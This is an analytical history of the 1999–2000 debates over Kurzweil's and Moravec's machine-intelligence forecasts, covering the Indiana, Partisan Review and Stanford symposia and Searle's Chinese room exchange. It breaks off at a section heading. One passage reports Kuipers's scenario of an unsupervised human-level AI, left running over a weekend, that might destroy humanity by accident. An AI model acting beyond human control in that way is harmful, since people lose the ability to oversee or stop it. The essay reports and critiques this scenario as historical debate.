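# The 2000 Stanford "Spiritual Robots" Symposium and How Scientists Judged Singularity Forecasts

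## The forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised a public symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000 titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" It centred on two books from 1999: Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Hans Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Kurzweil and Moravec both forecast that computers would match the human mind within a few decades and then outgrow it, and both gave dates. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, ran a special report on much the same forecasts, by then discussed under the name "the singularity". On both occasions, scientists and engineers from neighbouring fields publicly assessed the claims.

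The singularity is a forecast point at which machines more intelligent than humans make technical change too fast to predict or control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the word this sense in a 1993 essay. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he took the word from mathematics and physics because there it marks a place where familiar rules break down and what lies beyond is harder to know. In the same talk, he listed Kurzweil and Moravec under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years rather than days.

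### Two inventors with a record

Kurzweil had made his name by selling machines that recognise patterns. His first large commercial project was software that could read print in any typeface by looking for features that survive a change of font. A capital A has a closed triangular loop at the top, an opening at the bottom and a crossbar between. Kurzweil told the Computer History Museum's interviewer in *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (Spicer, 2009) that he had no clear use for the software until he sat next to a blind man on a plane. His company added a flatbed scanner and a speech synthesiser, and in 1976 it had a machine that read printed pages aloud. The musician Stevie Wonder was the first customer, and his complaints about thin electronic sound led to the Kurzweil 250, a synthesiser that imitated a grand piano. Kurzweil also worked on speech recognition.

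Moravec was a roboticist and a principal research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. His work went back to the Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle that in 1979 took about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. In the 1980s his laboratory devised a way to make reliable maps from noisy sensor data by dividing the surroundings into a grid and adding up the evidence that each cell was empty or occupied. Many research robots of the 1990s used maps of this kind to navigate.

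Neither man was easy to dismiss. The computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded the symposium's announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The announcement called the two men "distinguished computer scientists" and said their books were "not the works of crackpots". The organisers were trying to attract an audience, and their denial suggests that some people did suspect the books were crackpot work. Better evidence comes from sources with less of a stake. Harvard University Press had published Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children*, and Kirkus Reviews (1988) called him a "highly knowledgeable and creative talent", though it treated his scenarios as good fun. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society for computing, later gave Moravec (2003) space to repeat his forecast of human-scale robot intelligence before 2050.

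Moravec (1998) first published his most detailed argument, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, in what Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, introduced as the journal's first issue. Transhumanists, who believe that humans can and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death, were a friendly audience. But Moravec acknowledged that many long-time researchers in artificial intelligence scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines in a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable.

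### The dates

Two of the forecasts that give dates concern the Turing test and mind uploading. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with a computer and a person, and the computer passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Mind uploading, or simply uploading, means copying the pattern of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind continues there.

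| Forecast event | Kurzweil | Moravec |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap computer equals one human brain in processing power | about 2020, for $1,000 | before 2030, in a home computer |
| A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | no separate date; human-level intelligence by 2040 |
| Uploading | possible by 2029, routine by 2040 | a choice for many of our descendants, undated |
| Successors to humanity | by 2099, no clear line between people and machines | machines surpass us by 2050 |

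Kurzweil gave the uploading dates in an interview published with *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's March 1999 review of his book. That article places the $1,000 computer between 2020 and 2025, somewhat later than the table does. Kurzweil was confident enough in his Turing test forecast to bet on it against Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, who wagered that no machine would pass by 2029. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000, to go to a foundation of the winner's choice.

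Unlike the other rows, the last is partly about what the authors hoped for. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as children of our minds, and thought we would want them to surpass us, as parents want their children to surpass them. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, found the same forecasts alarming, and said so in an essay in *Wired* in April 2000.

Moravec had also been making forecasts for some time, and his date had moved. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) lists his earlier attempts. In a 1978 article, he thought a crash programme might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years by wiring together millions of microprocessors. Later versions of the article predicted it in twenty years, on machines costing millions of dollars. In 1988 he predicted it in forty years on a $10,000 computer, and in 1998 he again predicted it in forty years,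 but on a $1,000 computer. A sceptic could object that the predicted date moved back ten years between 1988 and 1998. In Moravec's defence, the predicted price fell tenfold over the same period, and he published the history of his forecasts himself.

### Growth by doubling

Both men started from the falling price of computing. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law alone could not support a forecast to mid-century, because transistors cannot shrink forever, and Kurzweil expected the shrinking to stop around 2020.

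Kurzweil argued that exponential growth in computing began before the chip and will outlast it, as one technology replaces another. He called this the law of accelerating returns. He plotted machines back to the equipment that tabulated the American census of 1890, and drew a smooth curve through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer make a vacuum tube smaller and still keep the vacuum in it, the transistor replaced it. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace the flat chip in the same way when it reached its limit. The four past transitions are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that a replacement will be ready the fifth time, so "law" overstates the evidence.

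Moravec made his own chart of computers from 1900 to 1997 and drew the even bolder conclusion that computing power per dollar was growing faster than exponentially. It had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He knew that experts in the semiconductor industry were predicting an end to this growth, but he pointed out that they had also done so in the mid-1970s, with careful reasons, and the industry had then sped up.

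For a constant doubling time the growth follows a simple formula:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here C₀ is the computing power that a given sum buys at the start, t is the number of years elapsed, and d is the doubling time in years. Calculating a date from the formula requires a starting value, a doubling time and a target. The target is the hard part because it requires an estimate of a brain's computing power.

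### What a brain is worth in MIPS

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a tiny step such as adding two numbers. To put the brain on the same scale, he looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer already did, and chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image roughly ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. He knew from his work on robot vision that a well-written program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

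High-end desktop computers were reaching 1,000 MIPS when the book came out. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS requires a 100,000-fold increase, or about 16.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that takes 25 years, until about 2024. It takes 17 years if computing power doubles every year, and 33 if it doubles every two years. Moravec's forecast of "before 2030" was therefore more cautious than his expected growth rate implied.

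Moravec offered one cross-check of his figure for the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the numbers agree. But the check is weak because Moravec had no independent measure of that fraction.

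Estimates of the brain's computing power depend on the method of counting. In *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got a tenth of his later figure. Moravec (2004) recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he switched to volume for *Robot* because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Anders Sandberg, whom the transhumanist journal invited to respond, doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, could stand in for the cortex. He instead counted signals between groups of cortical cells and got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's later figure. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations a second is the same number in different units. Kurzweil's estimate is higher than Moravec's partly because he wanted to simulate the neurons, whereas Moravec wanted efficient code that does the job of a few hundred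 neurons at once.

Kurzweil and Moravec differed by a factor of 100 in their estimates of the brain's computing power, yet their forecasts fell within a decade or so of each other. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or ten years at 18 months each. Large errors about the brain therefore change the forecast date relatively little, as long as exponential growth continues.

### Two routes to a mind

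This arithmetic covers only the hardware. Kurzweil treated the software as a separate and more interesting question, and his answer was to copy the brain. He expected scanners to become sharp enough to show how each region works. Researchers would then turn the data into working models and run them on computers with more than enough power. He told Spicer in 2009 that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had already modelled about twenty regions, including parts of the auditory and visual cortex. He expected models of the whole brain by 2029.

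Moravec's route ran through the market for household and factory robots. Companies had tried to sell mobile robots in the 1980s and mostly failed, because every change of route meant calling in a specialist. A robot that could map its own surroundings in three dimensions would not have that problem, and 1,000 MIPS was just enough for it. He planned to fit such a system to factory vehicles by about 2000, to see small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005, and to have by 2010 a "universal robot", a machine about the size of a person that could run a program for almost any simple chore. Sales would pay for the next improvement, and so on up a ladder of four generations, each lasting a decade:

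- A lizard-like robot with 5,000 MIPS, from 2010, does only what its programs spell out.
- A mouse-like robot with 100,000 MIPS, a decade later, learns on the job. Internal signals mark outcomes as good or bad, and it comes to prefer the actions that turned out well.
- A monkey-like robot with 5 million MIPS rehearses a task in a simulation of the world before trying it. The simulation covers people too, including what they like and dislike.
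- A human-like robot with 100 million MIPS, by 2040, adds a program that can reason in the abstract.

The steps follow the order of evolution, and Moravec found evolution's pace encouraging. By his figures, our ancestors took 300 million years to go from insect-like to lizard-like complexity, but only 50 million to go from monkey to human. On this view, perception and movement took longest to evolve, and reasoning came late and fairly quickly. He admitted that a uniform decade per step was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". The short-run forecast soon proved too bold, and by the end of 2000 he had moved the universal robot from 2010 to 2020 in *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind* (2000).

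The ladder is also slower than the hardware curve. Going from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS takes a little over 14 doublings, and Moravec allowed thirty years for them, or about two years each. This helps explain why he expected the computers to be ready in the 2020s but humanlike robots only around 2040.

### The missing premise

The formula gives a date when a certain amount of computing power will be available. Using it to predict when machines will be intelligent requires a further premise, that enough computing power, with a reasonable amount of engineering, produces a mind. The calculation doesn't include that premise, but Moravec argued for it. He observed that the computers available to AI projects stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 while their price fell, and that the field seemed to stall. Once their power began to increase, programs started to read text, recognise speech and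 steer cars across the country.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) thought the examples of vision, speech and chess were slanted, because many AI researchers had avoided those fields for needing so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems where they believed the limit was how much a program knew, which faster machines would not change. Hanson also asked Moravec why, if computing power determines the pace of AI progress, most AI researchers should not be dismissed and their salaries spent on supercomputers for the rest.

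Moravec considered a case in which 1,000 researchers, each with an ordinary workstation, would reach human-level AI in year 20. If all but ten were dismissed and the money went to hardware for those ten, they would have enough computing power by year 14. He did not believe they would succeed, because ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. He still held that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the day. But in his own example, success also depends on the number of attempts, and he had no curve for forecasting that.

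In 1999 he said what would count against his forecast. If computers reached the power of a whole brain and robots still lacked some particular human or animal skill, then brains would have something that computers lack, and the task would be to find out what it was. He saw no evidence of this yet.

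## How reviewers and academic panels received the books, 1999–2000

The first scholars to judge the books in print were philosophers. They doubted that a machine that did everything Kurzweil and Moravec expected would have a mind, but they mostly didn't challenge the projections of hardware growth. The Rutgers University philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed both books in the *New York Times* on 3 January 1999, along with one by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that the newspaper rated Kurzweil's book the best of the three, but that McGinn faulted all of them for relying too much on the Turing test. He regarded the test as an application of behaviourism, the doctrine that having a mind means behaving in certain ways.

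Moravec answered within days in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999* (Moravec, 1999). He complained that McGinn had called the Chinese room argument against machine understanding "devastating" and had found the last chapter of *Robot* "bizarre and incomprehensible". John Searle of the University of California, Berkeley, who invented the argument, soon used it against Kurzweil.

### Searle's argument

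Searle's review of Kurzweil's book, "I Married a Computer", appeared in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999. Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers "both can and will do everything he says they can and will do". He objected to the word "spiritual" in the book's title, by which Kurzweil meant conscious. Searle held that more computing power gives no reason to expect consciousness.

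The Chinese room, which he first published in 1980, is a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits locked in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe and passes them back. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. The argument can be set out in steps:

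1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols by rules that concern only their form.
2. Understanding requires a grasp of what the symbols mean.
3. The man follows the rules perfectly and grasps no meanings, so following such rules is not enough to supply them.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough, by itself, to produce understanding in any machine.

Searle called the form of the symbols "syntax" and their meaning "semantics". He thought Moore's law was irrelevant because none of the steps depends on speed. A faster man with a thicker rule book would handle more symbols per second and still not know what any of them meant.

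In his review, Searle applied a chess version of his Chinese room argument to Deep Blue. The machine examined 200 million positions a second, looked about twelve moves deep, and scored each final position on some 8,000 factors, such as how freely the pieces could move. It then chose the move that led to the best score. A man who had never heard of chess could follow the same procedure on paper, using symbols that could just as well stand for dance steps, and he would win without knowing he was playing. Moravec had used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power, but Searle thought the machine had no more to do with human psychology than a pocket calculator.

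Searle also accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation of a thing with a duplicate of it. A perfect computer model of the stomach does not digest pizza, and Searle saw no reason to expect a model of the brain to be conscious. He argued that brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes, and that a machine would need the same causal powers, which a symbolic description of those processes does not provide. He thought the same objection applied to neural networks, because an ordinary symbol-manipulating computer can carry out any computation that a network can.

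Searle had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of materials other than flesh, and he compared building one to building an artificial heart. But he thought engineers would first have to know how the brain produces consciousness, and that science had barely begun to find out.

His review also separates two senses of "intelligent". A person is more intelligent than a dog because of the person's mental processes. A chess computer is intelligent in a looser sense, because people designed it to get good results, and in that sense Searle accepted that it was more intelligent than Kasparov. This is a large concession, because a machine needs only the looser kind of intelligence to do someone's job or design a better machine. Searle's argument therefore doesn't count against the forecasts of the $1,000 computer of 2020 or the Turing test of 2029, and the Chinese room even presupposes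 a program that would pass the test. The argument does matter for uploading, because if Searle was right, people who gave up their bodies for a software copy would die, while the copy went on talking as if they had survived.

### Kurzweil's reply

The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Kurzweil and Searle's reply on 20 May. Kurzweil protested that he had never thought computing power was sufficient. His main proposal was to copy the brain's methods, and he said Searle had hardly mentioned it, which was a fair complaint about emphasis. Searle replied that he had found virtually nothing in the book about how the brain might produce consciousness.

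Kurzweil's best argument against the Chinese room was that the man in the room is only the central processing unit, and that the understanding lies in the whole pattern of the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Philosophers call this the systems reply, and Searle's opponents had defended it against him in an earlier exchange in The New York Review of Books. Searle answered that the man doesn't understand because he has no way to get from syntax to semantics, and that the whole room has no way either.

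Kurzweil's example damages the third step of the argument, which moves from a fact about the man to a claim about everything the rules could produce. A whole can have a property that none of its parts has. Searle's answer does not repair the step, because it assumes that the whole room has only syntax to work with. But Kurzweil also needed a reason to believe that the room understands, and his example only leaves that possibility open.

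Kurzweil also objected that the man would need millions of years to follow such a program. Moravec made the same point in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (Moravec, 1999), estimating that each second of conversation would take perhaps 50,000 years. (Using his own figure for the computing power of a whole brain, and assuming one instruction a second, it would take about three million years.) Searle replied that he had never supposed anyone could do it, and that billions of symbol manipulations no more produce meaning than a few do. Searle's logic holds, but the numbers weaken his argument because much of its appeal comes from picturing one man with one book, and people have no reliable intuitions about a system so much larger.

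Kurzweil also argued that a competent questioner would quickly expose a program that did not understand language. This assumes that convincing conversation proves understanding, which Searle denied.

On simulation, Kurzweil said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain's causal powers. He argued that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest pizza, and that doctors already used implants to treat deafness and Parkinson's disease. Searle thought the phrase was ambiguous. He wrote that his pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him in producing answers, but does not have the conscious thoughts that go with doing arithmetic.

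The stomach is a better example for Searle, since an artificial one would have to do real chemistry. Kurzweil needed thinking to be more like addition than digestion, because a machine that carries out the right steps does seem to really add. Searle disputed even this, arguing that a calculator contains only changing voltages, which amount to a sum only for the people who use it. The two men disagreed about what sort of thing a mind is, and neither offered an observation that would settle the matter.

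Moravec tried to answer this by arguing that a machine could supply its own interpretation. People attribute beliefs and feelings to one another, and a machine that could do the same could also attribute them to itself, so its inner life would no longer depend on outside observers. But Searle had already pointed out that he could program a computer to print "I am conscious", and Moravec needed to explain why self-attribution would be more than an elaborate version of that.

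Moravec was franker about a difficulty that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised. If a mind exists wherever some interpretation of a physical pattern finds one, then a sufficiently contrived interpretation will find minds in the moving particles of a rock. Moravec accepted this, and thought such minds were real but too hard for us to interpret, and so unable to affect our lives. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has a reason to reject the premise that a mind exists wherever an interpretation can find one.

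In a later, longer reply, excerpted in *RE: Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software* (Angelica, 2001), Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would show that the human brain understands nothing either. Searle could answer that we know from our own experience that brains understand, and that he denied only that running a program is what makes them understand.

### The Indiana symposium

At a symposium he organised at Indiana University on 6 March 1999, "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", the information scientist Rob Kling argued that a machine need not be conscious to replace people, but that somebody has to build it. His announcement, preserved in the mailing-list digest *12.0431 millennarian dooms* (Kambouris, Meister and Witmer, 1999), presented the alternatives as "the sublimest of hokum" or something to take truly seriously. Hofstadter gave the welcome and introduction,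 a little over a year before his own event at Stanford. The nine panellists, who did not include Kurzweil or Moravec, came from computing, information science, psychology, cognitive science, philosophy, sociology and English.

*Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (Los Angeles Times, 1999), by Gary Chapman of the University of Texas at Austin, reported that more than 300 people attended the symposium. Kling told Chapman that the authors were "extremely good at circumventing the industrial and economic ramifications of their predictions". He asked whether superintelligent machines were supposed to grow, spring up or come from companies. Companies build what customers pay for, and in Chapman's account of the objection, manufacturers wanted robot arms for particular jobs and had little use for a general-purpose intelligence. Kling added that society's pressing trouble was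 its dependence on "dumb" systems. His example was the year 2000 problem, the fear that programs storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century.

Unlike Searle's argument, Kling's bears on the forecast dates. The doubling formula leaves out demand, and Moravec's four generations of robots depended on sales of each to pay for the next. Moravec did have some evidence, since the mobile robots of the 1980s had failed because they were inflexible, which suggests demand for more general machines, at least in factories. Kling was also describing what firms ordered when nobody could sell them a general-purpose intelligence, and those orders are a poor guide to whether they would have bought one. His objection is a better reason to expect delay than to think such machines would never find a market.

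Chapman also quoted Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at Chapman's university and was not on the Indiana panel. Kuipers thought artificial intelligence had made a lot of progress in ten years, most of it invisible to the public because other kinds of programming had absorbed it. He called the field one of the half-dozen greatest scientific challenges of the day. But he pointed out that knowing how to split atoms does not oblige anyone to build a nuclear arsenal, and suggested that perhaps we should know about the issues in these books the way we know not to touch a hot stove.

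Kuipers returned to the danger seven years later in a short note, *What about the Singularity?* (2006), where he wrote that on some days the technologies he worked with "scare the daylights" out of him. He imagined that his laboratory built a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and left to celebrate without switching off the computers. Electronic components are six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain's. At a million times human speed, the machine would experience more than 8,200 years of subjective time in the 72 hours before Monday noon. Kuipers thought it would most likely have gone mad from boredom, so he did not worry very much. But if it had found ways to educate itself and create company, he could not imagine the limits of what it might do, including destroying humanity by accident.

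Kuipers's multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the first human-level machine runs a million times faster than a person. Kurzweil and Moravec forecast when a computer would match the brain's total processing, and a machine that only just did so would think at about human speed. Fast components do not change this because, as Kuipers noted, the brain makes up for its slow cells by using vast numbers of them at once. Making the machine a million times faster would take about 20 more doublings, or 30 years at 18 months each. The weekend in his story therefore belongs much later than the first human-level machine, unless that machine needs far less computing power than a brain.

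### The Partisan Review panel

Kurzweil defended his book in person at a conference held by *Partisan Review*, an American literary and political quarterly, which printed the proceedings as *Knowledge and Information Technology Symposium* (Partisan Review, 2000). The quarterly's editor, Edith Kurzweil, introduced the session and told the audience that Ray was there "not because he is my nephew, but because he is a genius". The family tie explains why a literary quarterly gave him the platform, but it does not discredit what anyone said, and the two main critics were not gentle.

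Edward Rothstein, a cultural critic at the *New York Times* with a background in music and mathematics, gave the formal response. He at first discussed the history of technological prophecy rather than whether the forecasts were probable. Edison had expected people to use the phonograph mainly for dictation, and enthusiasts had expected the aeroplane to bring peace. Rothstein wrote in *Partisan Review* that a panel at MIT in the late 1970s agreed unanimously that a desktop computer would have almost no real use. He thought people kept making such predictions partly because the impulse to make them can have a religious element.

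Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, disliked this line of attack. He had tried futurism in the 1960s, when futurists did not let one another reject a forecast merely because earlier ones had failed, since that ended all discussion. Rothstein replied that he had not drawn that conclusion. The MIT story would in any case have been an odd argument to use against Kurzweil, because its experts had expected too little.

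In the discussion, Rothstein came closer to Kurzweil's position than either philosopher had. The book had convinced him that he needed to rethink the nature of technological change. He still suspected that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought, and that a machine copy might take longer to build. Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold error would delay it by nine years, a millionfold error by seventeen and a billionfold error by twenty-six.

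These figures imply that computing power doubles every ten or eleven months, faster than even the yearly doubling that Moravec saw in the late 1990s. At 18 months per doubling, a billionfold error delays the brain-scale computer by 45 years, from 2020 to about 2065. Kurzweil's reply also covers only errors in the amount of computing. On the brain itself, he cited experiments in which researchers had imitated the workings of neurons and small clusters of them with reasonable accuracy, but imitating a whole brain remained a forecast.

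Stent questioned that step. He doubted that scientists would understand the brain well enough by the middle of the century to build a working replica, however much data they had on its anatomy and activity. Partisan Review records him as arguing that the brain is too complex for anyone to be sure of having all the data needed to copy it. He said that meteorologists still could not make reliable long-term forecasts, though the weather seemed a much simpler system.

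Faster computers do not solve this problem, because they do not help researchers identify which measurements they have left out. The comparison with the weather is less persuasive. Small errors in the starting data ruin a long-range forecast for a particular day, but a model can still produce realistic weather without predicting any actual storm. Similarly, an artificial brain might work without matching any particular person's. Stent's doubt is therefore more serious for uploading, which needs a faithful copy of one person, than for machine intelligence in general.

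Stent also made smaller corrections. Kurzweil had linked his law of accelerating returns to the second law of thermodynamics, which holds that disorder increases in an isolated system. Stent objected that human societies are not isolated. He also credited the historian Henry Adams with noticing that progress speeds up exponentially. In his Partisan Review reply, Kurzweil agreed that the second law had little relevance to the coming century, though he thought it would matter to the ultimate destiny of evolution.

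Two of Kurzweil's remarks that day bear on his dispute with Searle. He said that there is no objective scientific test for consciousness, and that people would come to accept machines as conscious because the machines would be convincing. Searle could have accepted this prediction, since it concerns only what people will believe. Kurzweil also said that if a scanned copy of him woke up in a machine while he was still alive, he would regard it as a different person and would probably end up jealous of it. This is hard to reconcile with his book's claim that human identity will come to reside in software and that people can live on through backups.

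### Who did the judging

All these critics gave their reasons at length, so readers can check each step without knowing how many colleagues agreed. The reviews are little help in estimating that number, because editors choose reviewers. Searle had been defending the Chinese room argument for almost twenty years when an editor gave him Kurzweil's book, so his verdict was predictable. Hofstadter made the opposite choice for the Stanford symposium, inviting no one who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain.

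Other signed reviews were sceptical for different reasons. James Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, wrote in an applied mathematics newsletter that the record of artificial intelligence offered little support for Moravec's thesis. The physicist Ian Hutchinson (2000), in *Essay Review*, placed Kurzweil's book in a genre that starts from plausible but unverified principles and extends them as far as the reader's patience allows. Felix Stalder (2000), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines (Review)*, found the book "in equal measures interesting and annoying", and perhaps a better guide to the world view of some computer scientists than to the future.

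Such verdicts do not establish a consensus among scientists. Moravec's own list, *Book Reviews of ROBOT*, has eighteen entries, most of them from newspapers, general magazines, booksellers' trade publications and science-fiction magazines. Only *Nature* and the mathematicians' newsletter are scientific periodicals. The Indiana symposium involved more academics than any review did, but Chapman reported only how many people came, not what they thought of the forecasts.

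## The Stanford symposium: the panel and its dispute over timing

At Stanford, Kurzweil and Moravec defended their forecast dates in person before other computing researchers, which neither had done at Indiana. The symposium ran from 1 pm to 5.30 pm on Saturday 1 April 2000, in a lecture hall in Stanford's science and engineering quad. Admission was free, and the last third of the programme was open to audience questions. The announcement that Engelbart forwarded listed seven sponsors at Stanford, including the departments of computer science and philosophy, the Symbolic Systems Program and the business school's futurist club.

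The organisers defended the books as "not the works of crackpots" by citing reviews "at the highest levels of the nation's press", many of them favourable. This is weak support, since McGinn and Searle wrote two of the most prominent reviews, and neither accepted that passing the Turing test would show that a machine had a mind. The organisers did acknowledge how the forecasts sounded, calling the scenarios "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking".

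Hofstadter moderated, and eight other people spoke. The four main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Bill Joy and John Holland, a professor of computer science and psychology at the University of Michigan. Holland had invented genetic algorithms, which improve solutions to a problem by variation and selection. The panel also included John Koza, who had extended Holland's idea to whole computer programs and called the result genetic programming. The other panellists were Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who headed an institute that searches for signals from other civilisations, and Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*.

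The organisers promised experts "in all the areas concerned". Kurzweil's proposed way of building a thinking machine relied on brain scanning, but the panel included no neuroscientist. At the *Partisan Review* conference, Stent had doubted that anyone could be sure of having all the data needed to copy a brain, and nobody on the Stanford panel could answer that doubt from their own research on brains.

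The crowd packed the hall and an overflow room with live video, according to an attendee's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* on Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers. The microphones failed and the lights dimmed abruptly, and the audience enjoyed the irony. Another attendee, in Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), put the crowd at 700 to 800, more than twice the number at Indiana.

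### The surviving record

The symposium nearly went without a public recording. The day before, Mike Steven, a subscriber to a transhumanist mailing list who could not come from England, was trying to persuade his employer to webcast it. He wrote that Chris Callison-Burch of Stanford would supply the tape if somebody else would digitise and host it. TechNetCast, the webcasting service of the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, took the job. Steven (2000) complained in *Stanford Spiritual Robots Webcast* that it had posted only Hofstadter's introduction by 27 May. The talks followed in June. Tripathi (2000), in *spiritual robots replace us?*, told humanities scholars that the Stanford Channel was also selling videotapes. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years in its notice *Controversial "Spiritual Robots"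 Debate now Online*. The group was not a neutral judge, since Merkle was one of its own people.

Two of the talks survive as transcripts. One, on Kevin Kelly's website, is of his own thirteen-minute talk. The other, on organism.earth, does not name its speaker, but he appears to be Moravec, because he describes Moravec's robots, dates and MIPS figures and refers to Kurzweil in the third person. Holland and Koza were the two who doubted the forecast dates, but their arguments come from listeners' notes, and a listener can easily get a number wrong.

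The Ceptual Institute attendee, for instance, understood Moravec to say that computers ran at 10 MIPS and needed at least 1,000 to mimic living things. In the transcript, Moravec says that computers already had 1,000 MIPS, which he compares to a small fish. The attendee's figure for existing computers was a hundred times too low, and 1,000 MIPS is a hundred-thousandth of the computing power Moravec estimated for a human brain.

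The accounts also disagree about the best-remembered joke of the day. In the Slashdot account, Holland asks Joy how much progress operating systems have made in thirty years, and Joy replies that the function of an operating system is fixed. Damien Broderick's *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000) quotes the *Wired News* version, in which Joy says that the size follows Moore's law and the function is fixed. Jeff Davis (2000), replying to Broderick, remembered Hofstadter asking the question and Joy answering, roughly, "A bigger pile of the same crap." The point in all three versions is that software had grown much faster than it had improved. In general, the notes are more reliable for the substance of the arguments than for their exact wording.

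### Hofstadter's choice of speakers

No panellist argued that intelligent machines were impossible or that Moore's law was about to fail. The attendee who wrote the Slashdot summary noticed this and reported Hofstadter's admission that it was partly his own doing, because he had invited no serious naysayers. According to the Ceptual Institute report, Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the deck. He wanted to ask how people should deal with conscious machines and what would become of humanity, rather than whether machines could be conscious. He put this as a rhyme, "Who will be 'we' in '93?", in which the year could be 2093, 2493 or any other that rhymed.

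Hofstadter had chosen panelists who accepted that machines could think. This was sensible, since Searle's objection would have taken up much of the afternoon without bearing on any of the forecast dates. But it means that we can't infer from the panel's agreement how many scientists thought such machines were possible. The disagreements are more informative, because even in this group, two of the computing researchers thought the task much harder than Kurzweil and Moravec did.

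Holland and Koza came from the same small school of research, so their doubts were not independent, although they turned out to have different reasons for them. The year before the symposium, Koza had contributed *Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Algorithms* (1999) to a volume in Holland's honour, arguing that results from his own laboratory proved Holland right about the uses of genetic algorithms in artificial intelligence.

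An anonymous commenter on Slashdot, who may not have attended, thought Hofstadter had picked the wrong speakers. The commenter wanted to hear from researchers in neural networks, machine learning, computational neuroscience and robotics, many of whom, the comment said, had chosen their careers because they realised that Moore's law might let them build intelligent machines within their lifetimes. The commenter contrasted them with people who wrote popular books, made millions or attracted press attention.

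The complaint is unfair to Moravec, who had been building robots since the 1970s, and to Holland and Koza, but it is justified for neural networks, the approach that later produced most of the field's advances, because no specialist in them spoke. The missing researchers were not necessarily sceptics. If the commenter was right about why they had entered the field, a panel of working researchers might have judged the forecasts more favourably than this one did.

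### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil spoke first and argued, as in his book, that new technologies would replace the chip and keep computing power growing, and that engineers would copy the brain from scans.

Craig Kaplan, whose unofficial notes on all the speakers appear in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), recorded a more dramatic forecast. Kurzweil said that by 2050, $1,000 would buy a computer at least as powerful as all the human brains on earth combined. He expected a $1,000 computer to match one brain in about 2020, so computers at that price would have to become about ten billion times as powerful in the next thirty years. That takes 33 doublings, or one every eleven months, nearly the same pace Kurzweil had assumed at the *Partisan Review* conference. At 18 months per doubling, the same growth would take fifty years, moving the date to 2070.

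The twenty-year difference comes entirely from the doubling time. Kurzweil had a century of data to support some exponential growth, but the shortest doubling times on his and Moravec's charts were also the most recent, and a few years of fast growth are a poor basis for extrapolating fifty years.

### Moravec's guppy

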